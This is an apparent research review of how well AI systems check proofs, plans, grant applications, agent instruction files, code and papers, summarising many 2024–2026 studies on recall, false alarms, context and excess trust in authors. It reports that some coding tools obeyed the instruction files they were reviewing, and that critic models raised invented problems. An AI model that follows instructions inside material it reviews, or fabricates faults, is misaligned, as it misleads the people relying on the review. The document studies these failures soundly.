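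The most serious error was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification of finite simple groups depends on. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof relied on an assertion to which the company found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and the company proved it another way, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The error had been in print for 40 years, and repairing it did not change the classification.

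Smaller projects show a similar pattern. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, found many errors and omissions in a human proof and repaired them all. Tan used no LLMs, so these finds came from formalisation rather than AI. *Ripple* (2026), which formalises results about computing with chemical reactions, reports unstated hypotheses and gaps in proof sketches and intermediate constructions, but in every case the published theorem was correct. These projects mostly formalised results that people already had good reason to believe, so they probably understate how often a broken proof means a false theorem.

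Formalisation can find gaps that AI reviewers miss when they read the same argument. Several independent AI reviews of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) failed to find gaps in two of its cases. Its author then had GPT-5.6 Sol translate the paper into Lean, which exposed the gaps within about a day, and GPT-5.6 Sol repaired them. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a sixty-page manuscript in which a human referee suspected an error but couldn't locate it. The author rebuilt the argument in Lean and found that it depended on a claim the manuscript had never proved.

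But a step that fails in Lean isn't always an error in the paper, because the translation may be wrong. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a project on a major result in quantum computing, recorded 25 suspected gaps. Nine were not discrepancies, and the team closed the other 16 by correcting the formal version. Reporting all 25 as errors would have wasted much of the paper's authors' time.

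Lean can also accept a proof of the wrong statement. In the equidistribution project, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the Lean proof still assumed things the paper hadn't established. Lean had checked that the conclusion followed from those assumptions, but it doesn't check whether the paper's theorem includes them. Xena therefore recommends further tests before anyone trusts AI-written Lean code as proof of a paper's claims.

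Errors can also enter when the findings are written up for the author. *KAPPA* (2026) combines Lean with LLM agents to check proofs in statistics papers, and its draft reports contained errors in every run. One draft advised a paper's authors to add an argument that none of the reviews had called for, and another listed a reasonable implicit step as a typo. A separate fact-checking agent caught such mistakes before the reports were delivered. After authors fixed one false lemma, the system verified the new version in 17 minutes for about $5.

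## Do AI advisers question a plan or only its details?

A failed proof has a bad step on the page, but a plan can be clear, consistent and arithmetically correct and still fail, because much of what determines whether it succeeds is outside the document. Its goal may be wrong, it may depend on a false belief about the world, or there may be a better option it doesn't mention. A reviewer who only checks parts of the text against each other will probably miss all of these problems.

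### A clinic with a careful budget

Suppose a charity wants to open a weekday clinic in a town of 6,000 people. Running it will cost £300,000 a year, and the health service will pay £30 per visit. The charity expects 40 patients a day for 250 days a year, which would exactly cover the cost. Its plan includes a month-by-month schedule and quotes from three builders. The charity got the figure of 40 by counting the visits residents now make to doctors elsewhere and assuming, without asking the residents, that all of those visits will move to the clinic.

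| Comment on the plan | What it questions |
|---|---|
| "You allow two weeks for the safety inspection, which usually takes six." | The schedule |
| "The budget leaves out insurance." | The budget |
| "Consider market research to confirm demand." | The assumption, vaguely |
| "You break even only if everyone switches. If half stay with their present doctor, you lose £150,000 a year. Hold a weekly session in the town hall first and count who comes." | The assumption |
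| "If people mainly struggle to reach the existing surgery, a minibus might cost much less." | The choice of a clinic |

The first two comments are useful, and the one about the inspection might save the charity from paying nurses for a month with no patients. But if only 20 people a day come, a realistic schedule won't keep the clinic open. The third comment is on the right subject, but it would fit almost any business plan and doesn't show how much depends on the answer.

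A reviewer can write the fourth comment just by noticing that the whole budget depends on how many residents will switch, and that nobody has checked that number. Knowing that the number is wrong, perhaps because most residents work in the city and see a doctor there, takes local knowledge that an AI reviewer is unlikely to have.

### An adviser for small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a field experiment that Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran in 2023 with 640 Kenyan business owners. A random half got access to a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the other half got links to business-training guides. All the owners reported their revenue and profits in surveys before and after.

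On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. Among businesses that started below the median, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it, while among businesses that started above the median, those with the adviser may have done over 15% better. The statistical evidence is stronger for the harm than for the benefit, which could still be due to chance.

Owners asked most often about new business ideas, managing money and farming. The adviser's instructions were to learn about the business and then offer three to five easy strategies. They didn't include looking for faults in the owner's existing plans, so the experiment tested advice rather than critique. Still, the published conversations show how this adviser handled an assumption built into a question.

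One milk seller raised prices after a supplier did, and some customers left. The seller asked how to make them understand that the increase came from further up the supply chain. The seller assumed they left because they didn't understand this, but they may have found cheaper milk. The adviser accepted the assumption and offered five ideas, including signs in the shop and loyalty points.

Later the seller decided to add other dairy products. This time the adviser suggested asking customers what they wanted and trying a small quantity first. But these were items 1 and 3 in a list of five. The seller typed "2", for finding suppliers, so the next message covered only suppliers. Customers disliked the new products. When the seller reported that yoghurt hadn't worked, the adviser suggested making cheese, without asking why the yoghurt had failed.

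"Market research" was the second most common heading in the adviser's suggestions across the experiment, so the adviser could recommend testing demand. But at least in the milk seller's case, it didn't recommend doing this first.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. A cybercafé owner with a stronger business began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers. Weaker owners more often cut prices or advertised. About 53% of those with the AI adviser mentioned discounts or advertising among their changes, against 41% of those without it. Columbia Business School's summary of the study points out that such moves can cost money without addressing a business's underlying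 problems.

Discounts and advertising must suit some businesses, since 55% of the stronger owners without the adviser also mentioned them. They probably don't suit others, and the adviser left owners to work out whether they suited their own. GPT-4 is now far behind the leading models, so the experiment is better evidence of how people use a list of suggestions than of what today's systems would suggest.

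### When the request contains a false premise

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) directly tested whether models challenge premises known to be false. The study turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests of five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. Models that reason step by step before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the request was a demand.

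The researchers also read 240 replies in which two of the models had backed a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

Someone who hands over a finished plan has usually settled on its assumptions and wants help with the rest, so the request is closer to a demand than to a neutral question. A general tendency to agree with the user would make an AI adviser even less likely to question those assumptions. But the models, which included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all date from 2025 or earlier.

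Newer models did better on a narrower test. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 mechanics problems and made an impossible version of each by changing a value or an assumption. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. The researchers later retested four models from one provider, this time letting them answer "flawed" and asking them to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. Asking an AI reviewer to look for flaws can therefore make it less accurate when the work is sound.

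In both tests, the models could in principle have detected the false premise from published facts or the laws of mechanics. But a model can't learn from its training data how many people in one town are willing to change doctors. It can only point out that nobody has checked, and neither test measured whether models do this.

### Grant applications and planned experiments

A grant application is a plan that someone reviews before the work starts. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted 42 different flaws, one at a time, in six real applications to a British funder of engineering and physical sciences. A small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, then reviewed each altered application, either whole or section by section. The table shows how often its reviews clearly identified the flaw.

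| Planted flaw in | Whole application at once | Section by section |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funder's call | 35% | 53% |
| Budget | 26% | 36% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% |
| The team's skills | 7% | 11% |
| Impact (who benefits, and how) | 4% | 30% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% |

When the model read everything at once, it caught flaws in the budget about six times as often as flaws in the impact. The clinic's charity would likewise get help with its costs but little on whether anyone would benefit. Reviewing the sections separately nearly closed the gap between budget and impact, much as separate stages helped the AAAI-26 system find errors in a paper's story. A third version of the reviewer combined five personas, including a "Methodological Sceptic", and did no better than reviewing everything at once.

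The top row probably overstates the model's ability. The researchers created those flaws by altering the funder's call rather than the application, and they suspect the model detected departures from the usual wording of such calls. In the bottom row, the model missed nearly all the unexplained abbreviations and vague passages, seemingly because it inferred their meaning. This is the opposite of what people usually complain about.

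Experienced grant reviewers found most of the model's comments valid, but the comments tended to be about compliance matters such as data-protection rules and environmental sustainability. Human reviewers tended to make one broad judgement that the ethics were adequate. The study tested one small model on six applications from one university, so it is weak evidence of how the best current systems would perform.

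*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) tested much stronger models on plans for machine-learning experiments. An LLM wrote up experiments that human researchers had designed and published, each as a proposal of about 1,050 words. The LLM then made a second version of each proposal with one flaw that stopped the experiment from supporting its claim, typically changing 2% of the text. Models judged each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder version both times, which random guessing would do for 25% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 did so for 78% of 1,858 pairs.

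That figure may understate the model's ability, since the researchers had removed pairs that were easy for several models, and they estimate that about 14% of the remaining pairs don't contain a clear flaw. But a real plan doesn't come with a sound version for comparison. When Opus 5 scored each proposal separately, it gave the sound one the higher score 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

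The models' explanations reveal more than their scores. Often a model identified the flaw and then excused it. In one pair, the flawed design leaked information that the experiment should have withheld, and the model preferred it because the proposal disclosed the leak. Other models favoured a flawed design because it followed common practice or described its procedure in more detail. If models judge other plans the same way, three builders' quotes and a month-by-month schedule could make them more confident in the clinic, though neither is evidence that patients will come.

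### Requirements, designs, protocols and business plans

For other kinds of plan, the evidence is thin. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well an off-the-shelf LLM could find faults in software requirements, which are statements of what a system must do. The LLM almost always missed incorrect requirements and was unreliable on unnecessary ones. It did better, though still not well, on ambiguous wording and departures from the expected form. A reader can find ambiguous wording in the text itself, but recognizing an unnecessary requirement takes knowledge of what the customer wants. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that using an LLM as a support tool harmed people's own inspection of requirements.

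A software design document explains how the parts of a program will fit together. Elberzhager, Gerbershagen and Ginkel (2026), in *Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents*, compared two older models with two human architects on two projects. The models' ratings were closer to the architects' on the better-documented project. But two projects are too few to establish much, and the ratings assessed the documents, which may be excellent even if the design doesn't suit its purpose. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) warns that general models lack the specialised knowledge for higher-level review, and that some checks require several documents at once. According to *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026), a recent literature review found hardly any work on whether LLMs can evaluate qualities such as how easily a design can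 be changed later.

Medical research protocols submitted to ethics boards would make a good test of AI advisers, but there is no settled standard of human review to compare them with. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, a pilot study of ChatGPT, describes Japanese boards whose comments range from "no issues" to a structured assessment of a study's design, risks and benefits.

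Business planning is the closest parallel to clinical work, but the most relevant trial tested practice with AI rather than AI review of plans. Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI*, had students on summer entrepreneurship courses work through business scenarios with simulated AI peers designed to challenge them. These students scored significantly higher on their final business plans than students who had standard AI tools. The result is encouraging, but we can't tell from the scores whether the students had tested their assumptions or only written better plans. None of these studies measured how often an AI reviewer notices that a person's business plan depends on an unchecked assumption.

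### Rules for coding agents

Instruction files are a better-documented kind of plan. An instruction file is a page of ordinary prose that tells AI coding agents how to work on a project, such as which commands to run, which conventions to follow and which folders to leave alone. No automatic test can determine whether a rule in it is wise. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files. AI wrote or helped to write about a third of the changes, and people apparently wrote the rest. Only 28% of the pull requests got a substantive comment on the instructions.

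The table shows selected concerns as a share of each group's comments.

| What the comment questioned | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Something missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A false statement about the project | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Content with no practical value | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Whether a rule should exist at all | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| A conflict with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
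| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

Two comments closely fit the common complaint that AI advisers question only a plan's details. One AI reviewer pointed out a misspelling of "multiple". On another project, a person objected to instructing an agent to do a job that an automatic checker already did. Like the clinic's minibus, the checker was an alternative missing from the plan.

Reviewers may not mention everything they can find, so Yang and colleagues also ran three coding tools on 446 of the pull requests, with access to the whole project. People had raised 1,912 valid concerns about them. OpenCode found 3.9% of these concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together the tools found 6.9%, whereas similar tools have found about 40% of human reviewers' concerns about code.

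The paper attributes this to a blindness to questions of judgement, such as whether a rule is needed, but its figures only partly support that. The tools also missed nearly all of the 76 human comments on formatting, which takes very little judgement. OpenCode and Claude Code each found five of the 98 comments on whether a rule should exist, slightly above their overall rate. Some of the failure looks more like lack of effort, since about a third of Codex's reviews were brief dismissals that never engaged with the instructions. Each tool ran its standard review only once, and a request written for instruction files might have produced better results. The test also used human comments as its answer key, which has the usual drawbacks.

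The missed concerns weren't trivial, however. Where the outcome was known, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one tool caught.

Part of the difference between people and tools is probably knowledge. A tool can tell from the project's files that a command doesn't work, but often only the people who run the project know whether they want a rule or why they dropped an old one. Another cause, specific to instruction files, is that a coding tool loads the file as guidance for itself before reviewing it. In several cases, the tool obeyed the rules it was supposed to assess.

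Neither cause accounts for every problem the AI missed. In one case, a human reviewer objected that a file mentioned an old folder that didn't exist. OpenCode had access to the whole project, but it praised the file for getting the folder structure right.

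## Why do AI reviewers miss what matters, and what helps?

OpenCode had access to the whole project when it praised a file that mentioned a nonexistent folder, so missing information can't explain every failure. People also blame too little effort, too much trust in the author, training that rewards the wrong habits, and ignorance of what the work is for. These all sound plausible, and the best way to choose among them is to change one thing about the reviewer and see whether its comments improve.

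Kim and colleagues used written remarks from 45 scientists who had rated AI reviews to list 16 weaknesses that AI reviewers often showed and human reviewers didn't. Three of these accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms. The AI reviewers lacked knowledge of which methods a subfield accepts as normal, lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, and were too harsh about minor issues. The remarks describe these failures well, but they can't show what would prevent them.

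### Missing context

A reviewer who sees only the two changed functions in the library's program cannot know about the nightly email. Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, tested how much it helps to show the reviewer more. They had DeepSeek-V3 review 1,438 passages of changed code in the programming language Go, none longer than 20 lines. An older model then edited the code as each comment suggested. A review counted as successful if any of its comments led to exactly the edit that the programmer had made after a human review.

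| What DeepSeek-V3 saw and wrote | Successful reviews |
|---|---|
| Changed lines only, one comment | 17.2% |
| Changed lines only, a list of comments | 21.8% |
| The same, plus random code from files in the same change | 23.0% |
| The same, plus the surrounding function | 23.6% |
| The same, plus similar code from files in the same change | 24.0% |
| The same, plus the surrounding function and similar code | 25.6% |
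| All of that, plus definitions and uses of each name | 24.9% |
| Two lists combined, one with the best context and one without | 28.0% |
| The human reviewer's own comment | 36.1% |

The best context raised the success rate from 21.8% to 25.6%, but adding the same amount of random code produced about a third of that gain. Reviews with context also contained more comments (4.1 on average, up from 3.1), which gave them more chances to succeed.

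A fairer comparison gives the model two attempts in both conditions. One list without context succeeded in 314 cases. Adding a second list without context raised that to 353, while adding one with context raised it to 403, so context helped more than repetition. However, Sun and colleagues had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so a second attempt without context had little chance of finding anything new.

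Adding more context sometimes made the review worse. In one project, a line that handled encrypted (TLS) traffic was labeled "http". DeepSeek-V3 caught the mistake when given similar code with the matching label, but missed it when the researchers also added the definitions.

The study provides much less evidence about bad designs, because an objection to a programmer's whole approach would rarely lead to an exact match with an edit to 20 lines. The results show that context helps a model find local mistakes, which is useful but doesn't address the main complaint.

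*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. When eight models saw only the changed lines and a short summary, they found between 15% and 31% of the issues that people had raised, and every model did worse with more context. But each prompt was limited to 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (words or fragments of words), so even the fullest one contained only a tiny part of a project. The result is therefore better evidence against adding snippets of code to a short prompt than against letting a reviewer read the project.

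*AACR-Bench* (2026) links missing context most directly to superficial comments. Some of its AI reviewers received code chosen by a search program. When the program chose badly, these reviewers reliably caught only problems visible in the changed lines, such as spelling mistakes and style violations. Reviewers that looked up code themselves had an advantage.

OpenAI found the same advantage when it built the code reviewer in Codex, its coding tool. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) compared GPT-5 reading only the changed lines with GPT-5 able to search the project and run its code. The second version caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. This supports the explanation, but the second version could also check possible bugs by running the code, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from seeing more of the project.

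AI reviewers can miss a problem even when they have access to the relevant material. In Yang and colleagues' test on code, leading models nearly always opened the faulty file but often missed the bug.

### Effort and repetition

A model that reads a long paper in one go may spend too little of its reasoning on the page with the error. The simplest remedy is to run the reviewer again, but Jayaram and colleagues illustrate how this leaves the author with too many comments to check. If each run lists 10 possible issues and has a 10% chance of including the one critical error, ten runs produce about 100 comments, and on average only one of them identifies the error.

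The author may not be that lucky. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten finds the error is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

So about one author in three would check 100 comments and still not learn of the error. At five minutes per comment, checking them would take more than eight hours. Raising the chance of catching the error to 90% would take 22 runs and 220 comments, though removing duplicates would shorten the list. Real runs also aren't independent, because a model that misses an error for lack of some fact will probably miss it every time.

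*SWR-Bench* (2025) tried this on code, using another model call to merge up to ten reviews of the same change. Recall improved more than precision, and false alarms remained the main obstacle to a better overall score.

Asking for a second look in the same conversation can also make a review less reliable. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested models' reviews of AI output. When a model reviewed work in the session that had produced it, 26.2% of its findings were correct, and this fell to 21.0% after a second pass. In a fresh session, 31.5% were correct, with about the same recall. The advantage of a fresh session may be smaller for human work, because the reviewing model didn't produce it.

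Using several different models helps less than one might hope, because a panel of AI reviewers brings less variety than a human panel of the same size. Kim and colleagues found an overlap of 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3.1% between pairs of people.

Dividing the work is more promising. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which assigns parts of a paper to separate agents, found far more errors in proofs than a single call to the same model. The AAAI-26 system improved similarly when it examined a paper's story separately. Both systems also used more computation and gave each step a specific task, so it isn't obvious which change helped.

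An older experiment, *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024), partly separates the two. It used a version of GPT-4 that could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, and split each paper among several copies that exchanged messages under the direction of a "leader". One setup used nearly the same instructions as a single agent that read the parts in turn. Another added specialists in experiments, clarity and impact. The table compares the comments from these setups with those of real reviewers.

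| Reviewer | Comments per paper | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one-line request | 19.7 | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| One agent, detailed instructions | 11.6 | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| Several agents, nearly the same detailed instructions | 8.5 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Several agents with specialists | 19.8 | 15.8% | 4.4% |
| Another human reviewer | 4.7 | 9.4% | 12.0% |

Dividing the paper without adding specialists lowered recall, but adding them nearly doubled it. The extra comments can't fully explain the gain, because the one-line request produced just as many comments with less than half the recall. In a separate user study, the specialists cut the share of generic comments from 60% to 29% and raised the number of good comments from 1.7 to 3.7 per paper, though most comments still weren't good.

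The specialists followed a better procedure than the other agents but had no extra knowledge. The experiments specialist first used the paper's claims to design the tests it would expect to see, then compared them with the tests in the paper. Without this step, the system could criticise a bad experiment but had trouble noticing a missing one. A reviewer who did the same for the school-water memo would probably plan a test that included schools without filters before reading about the town's test, and would then notice that the town's test included none.

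Models find it surprisingly hard to notice what a paper leaves out. While tuning their system's instructions, D'Arcy and colleagues deleted whole sections from some papers and inserted absurd claims in others, and the system often failed to comment on these changes. These experiments give more support to the idea that a reviewer needs to know what to look for than to the idea that it simply needs more time.

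### Taking the author's word

AI reviewers may also accept too much of what an author tells them. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compared reviews of 500 machine-learning papers with the limitations the papers' authors had admitted. GPT-4o's reviews overlapped with those admissions 4.5 times as much as human reviews did. Three other models showed the same tendency.

In one example, the authors wrote that they had relied on a single main measure of quality, hadn't varied their training settings in most runs, and couldn't fully explain why their method worked. The AI review listed each of these as a weakness. An author could exploit this habit by admitting a few small, easily fixed faults, which might keep the review from addressing larger ones.

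Ye and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the models lacked independent critical thinking. But human reviewers may notice the same limitations and see no point in repeating them, which could explain some of the gap. Having the models review the same papers without the limitations sections would help test these explanations. If a model were only copying, most of its comments on those limitations should disappear.

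In another test, which is harder to explain away, they gave one reviewing system only the title, abstract and introduction of each paper. Its average rating fell only from 5.34 to 5.11 on a ten-point scale, even though it had seen the papers' claims and almost none of the evidence.

More information can even make a model less critical. In one of the Go cases, the human reviewer pointed out that the new code still needed to check for an error. DeepSeek-V3 listed this problem first when it was given only the changed lines. When it was also given the surrounding code, it wrote four comments that only justified the programmer's changes.

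The remedy for too much trust is to make the reviewer check claims by some means other than reading. This could mean running code, as OpenAI's reviewer can, or searching for a counterexample to a theorem, which is how the Paper Assistant Tool exposed a false claim that a single model call had accepted. The false alarm about OpenSSL got past many AI readers, but one practical test disproved it.

These cases support the explanation fairly well, at least for work that a computer can test. A computer can test much less of an essay or a business plan. The nearest equivalent there is probably to decide what evidence a claim needs before looking at what the author supplies, as MARG's specialist did.

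### What training rewards

Chatbots learn partly from people's ratings. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If raters like feedback that is long, agreeable and visibly thorough, the chatbot will learn to write that kind of feedback whether or not it identifies the main fault.

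There is evidence for parts of this explanation. Researchers at NeurIPS gave reviews higher marks when only padding had been added. In Li and colleagues' comparison of 12 LLMs, even the tersest model wrote longer reviews than people did on average. But this length could have other causes, such as instructions to cover several headings. The claim that raters' tastes cause nitpicking is still conjecture. A proper test would train two copies of a model on ratings that differ only in how they treat length and tone, then compare the copies' reviews.

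In a related experiment at OpenAI, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and recorded them, then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they had planted the bugs themselves, they knew at least one thing that a good critique had to mention.

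Without a planted bug, raters agreed with one another less, and critics trained only on those ratings did much worse. Raters who don't know what is wrong may struggle to check an obscure criticism or notice that a critique omits something important. The experiment therefore suggests that critics learn more from ratings when the raters already know about a real fault, which is a narrower claim than the usual one.

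CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also raised far more nitpicks and invented problems than people did, though fewer than ordinary ChatGPT.

Bugs found and nitpicks raised tended to increase together, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both. McAleese and colleagues built a control for this trade-off. Their system generated 28 possible critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

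predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus made the critiques more thorough but also produced more spurious complaints, and the researchers didn't know which setting was best. Having a contractor edit CriticGPT's list worked better than changing the setting. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer made-up ones.

The reviewer that OpenAI built later for Codex takes a clearer position. Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. They wanted to maximise

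P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment can be right and still not be worth making, as the formula shows with some invented numbers. Suppose a reviewer is only 20% sure that the library's nightly email will send wrong bills. Fixing them would take staff 600 minutes, checking the suspicion takes 10, and the patience lost to a false alarm counts as another 5. The value of the comment is 0.2 × 600 − 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 106 minutes. A remark about a misspelled description may be certainly correct, but if it saves one minute and takes two to deal with, its value is −1 minute.

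Training specifically for code review made the Codex reviewer's comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, and after 53% of its comments on human-written code. These are good signs for precision, but the lack of comments on a pull request doesn't mean the code was sound.

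OpenAI also uses AI reviewers to help train models that write code. These reviewers are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less, so a model might learn to complain too much. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat a reviewer used for training as a different system from one that advises programmers.

### Deciding what comes first

The Codex formula requires an estimate of the cost saved, which depends on what the work is for. A reviewer that doesn't know who uses a program, or what a field already takes for granted, has little basis for that estimate. The Go study shows how much this can limit a reviewer even when it notices the problem. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 17.2% of the time when it had to choose the single most important issue and 21.8% when it could list every issue. Some of the problems it missed when limited to one issue were ones it ranked second or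 lower.

The next table shows how many of the first comments an author would need to read from the two combined lists.

| Order of the comments | First comment | First three | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model ranked them, with the context list first | 19.0% | 24.3% | 28.0% |
| After an LLM reordered them by quality | 18.0% | 23.4% | 28.0% |
| After removing comments that led to no new edit | 20.7% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

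The LLM reordered the comments by scoring them on qualities such as readability and relevance, and the new order was slightly worse. A comment can be clear and specific without being important.

The last row is less impressive than it looks. Sun and colleagues used an editing model to remove comments that caused no edit, or the same edit as an earlier comment. The same model decided whether a review had succeeded, so the filter could remove only failures and duplicates. It cut the average list from 7.2 comments to 3.4, but a programmer might have understood some of the discarded comments.

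*PRISM* (2026) reports better results for ranking in reviews of research papers. The automated systems it tested generally put major flaws before minor ones, and at most conferences their ordering was statistically indistinguishable from that of human reviewers. Both results may be right, because putting a missing experiment ahead of a typo is easier than guessing which of several reasonable comments a particular programmer would act on. An order can also look sensible when the worst flaw is missing from the list, and two of the systems in *PRISM* consistently found fewer major flaws than people did.

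Limiting the number of comments a model can make may help or hurt its results, depending on how researchers score them. In the study of college essays by Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, GPT-5.1 matched instructors better when it could make only one point per paragraph, because the score penalised extra comments. The Go study counted a success anywhere in the list, so a limit could lower the model's score but not raise it. The first way of scoring is probably more realistic for someone with little time.

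Kim and colleagues limited their AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, which may also have helped. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported 60.0% of the time, more often than those of each paper's best human reviewer, but the study did not test the AI reviewers without the limit.

**Permission to say nothing.** Every AI reviewer in that study made at least two criticisms of each paper, although the instructions set a maximum but no minimum. The models didn't necessarily invent complaints, since a manuscript that hasn't been through peer review probably has at least two faults. A proper test of whether permission to say nothing helps would have to include some papers with no serious faults.

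One prompt in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) told the model not to comment if the code was satisfactory and not to describe what the code did. Nine developers then used the tool for fifteen days. When asked what was wrong with unsatisfactory reviews, four said the reviews sometimes just explained the code, and three said the reviews focused on irrelevant areas. The models were small and old, and the trial didn't compare prompts with and without the instruction not to comment on satisfactory code.

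In the Go study, the filter left 30 of the 1,438 cases with no comments, although a human reviewer had found something worth changing in every case. The researchers think the system sensibly declined to give low-value advice in those 30 cases, but an ideal reviewer would have commented on all of them.

The Codex reviewer is better evidence that instructions can control how much a model reports. Developers can tell it to mention only the most critical and certain problems or to share as many findings as possible, and its balance of precision and recall shifts accordingly.

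**Rubrics and aims.** Checklists of things to look for have helped less than one might expect. Removing the list of defect types from the full Go system lowered its success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, while making the model report one issue instead of a list lowered it by 4.9. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' expert instructions changed how Gemma argued more than what it criticised. But a rule about subject matter can have a large effect. In *FOXGLOVE*, the instructions excluded grammar, and the models wrote about argument.

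None of these experiments isolates the effect of knowing the author's aims. A good test would give two copies of a reviewer the same work, but give only one of them the author's aims. Trębacz and colleagues explain that their training checkers can have extra information about the task and don't have to infer what the developer intended. A reviewer of everyday code often has incomplete specifications, which makes it more likely to object to something the programmer did on purpose.

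### What better models have changed

Missing context is a weaker explanation for what AI reviewers miss now that they can search a whole project and decide what to open. Low effort is also less of a problem, since recent models can work through every page of a long paper. False alarms have fallen too, at least on short programs, where the newer models in Farrag's study rejected far fewer correct solutions than the older ones.

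AI reviewers have improved more at reading papers than at judging what matters in them. Ghosh and colleagues found that GPT-5 drew less than 30% of its criticisms from the appendix, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol drew about 60% to 70%. GPT-6 Astra's share stayed above half whether it received the whole paper at once or used Codex to choose which parts to read.

The newer models also almost never criticised a paper's opening pages, where authors explain their problem and why it matters, while human reviewers often did. The two groups reviewed papers from different years, but the contrast is large and fits the earlier evidence that models accept an author's framing.

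However, Ghosh and colleagues' prompt only named the conference and asked for a review in its style, so their results show what models emphasise when nobody tells them what to put first. Adding a sentence that asks the model to start with the paper's main claims might change the results considerably. Models already rank faults better when the consequences are easier to see. In Yang and colleagues' test on code, for example, Claude Opus 5 put most of the bugs it found near the top of its list.

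Excessive trust has been a more persistent problem for AI reviewers than missing context. In the same test, six leading models approved the faulty Selenium condition because they relied on its description. Ye and colleagues tested only models from 2024, so it isn't clear whether newer ones repeat authors' admitted limitations as often.

The lack of information from outside the document is probably the problem that has changed least. A stronger model can identify that the clinic's budget depends on how many residents will change doctors, but it still can't work out the number from the plan. Someone would have to provide that number, and in most of these tests the reviewer had no way to request it.

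## Do people revise the substance after AI feedback?

Even an excellent comment may not lead to better work, and the most important criticisms are probably the least likely to produce good revisions. The charity's manager could correct the clinic's inspection schedule in a minute, but testing demand would take months and might end the project, so the manager would be tempted to fix only the schedule.

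Some people do revise the substance after AI feedback. Jayaram and colleagues report that authors ran new experiments after using Google's Paper Assistant Tool. But research on revision mostly measures whether people changed anything and whether a grader preferred the result, which are easier to measure than whether the substance changed.

### A year of student essays

PEER is a free tool from the Technical University of Munich that comments on school essays in German. In *Democratizing Writing Support with AI*, Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci analysed 23,650 submissions from December 2023 to November 2024. Students used the tool voluntarily and could revise and resubmit a text, but did so for only about 15% of texts. The researchers identified 2,800 of these series of drafts and had OpenAI's o1 score the first and last draft in each.

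The overall score rose by an average of 0.067 points on a five-point scale. The standardised effect was r = .17, where .1 usually counts as small and .3 as medium. The score rose in about 19% of chains, fell in 13% and stayed the same in 67%.

| What o1 scored | Kind | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Content | +0.138 |
| Main part | Content | +0.073 |
| Logic of the argument or plot | Content | +0.056 |
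| Introduction | Content | +0.049 |
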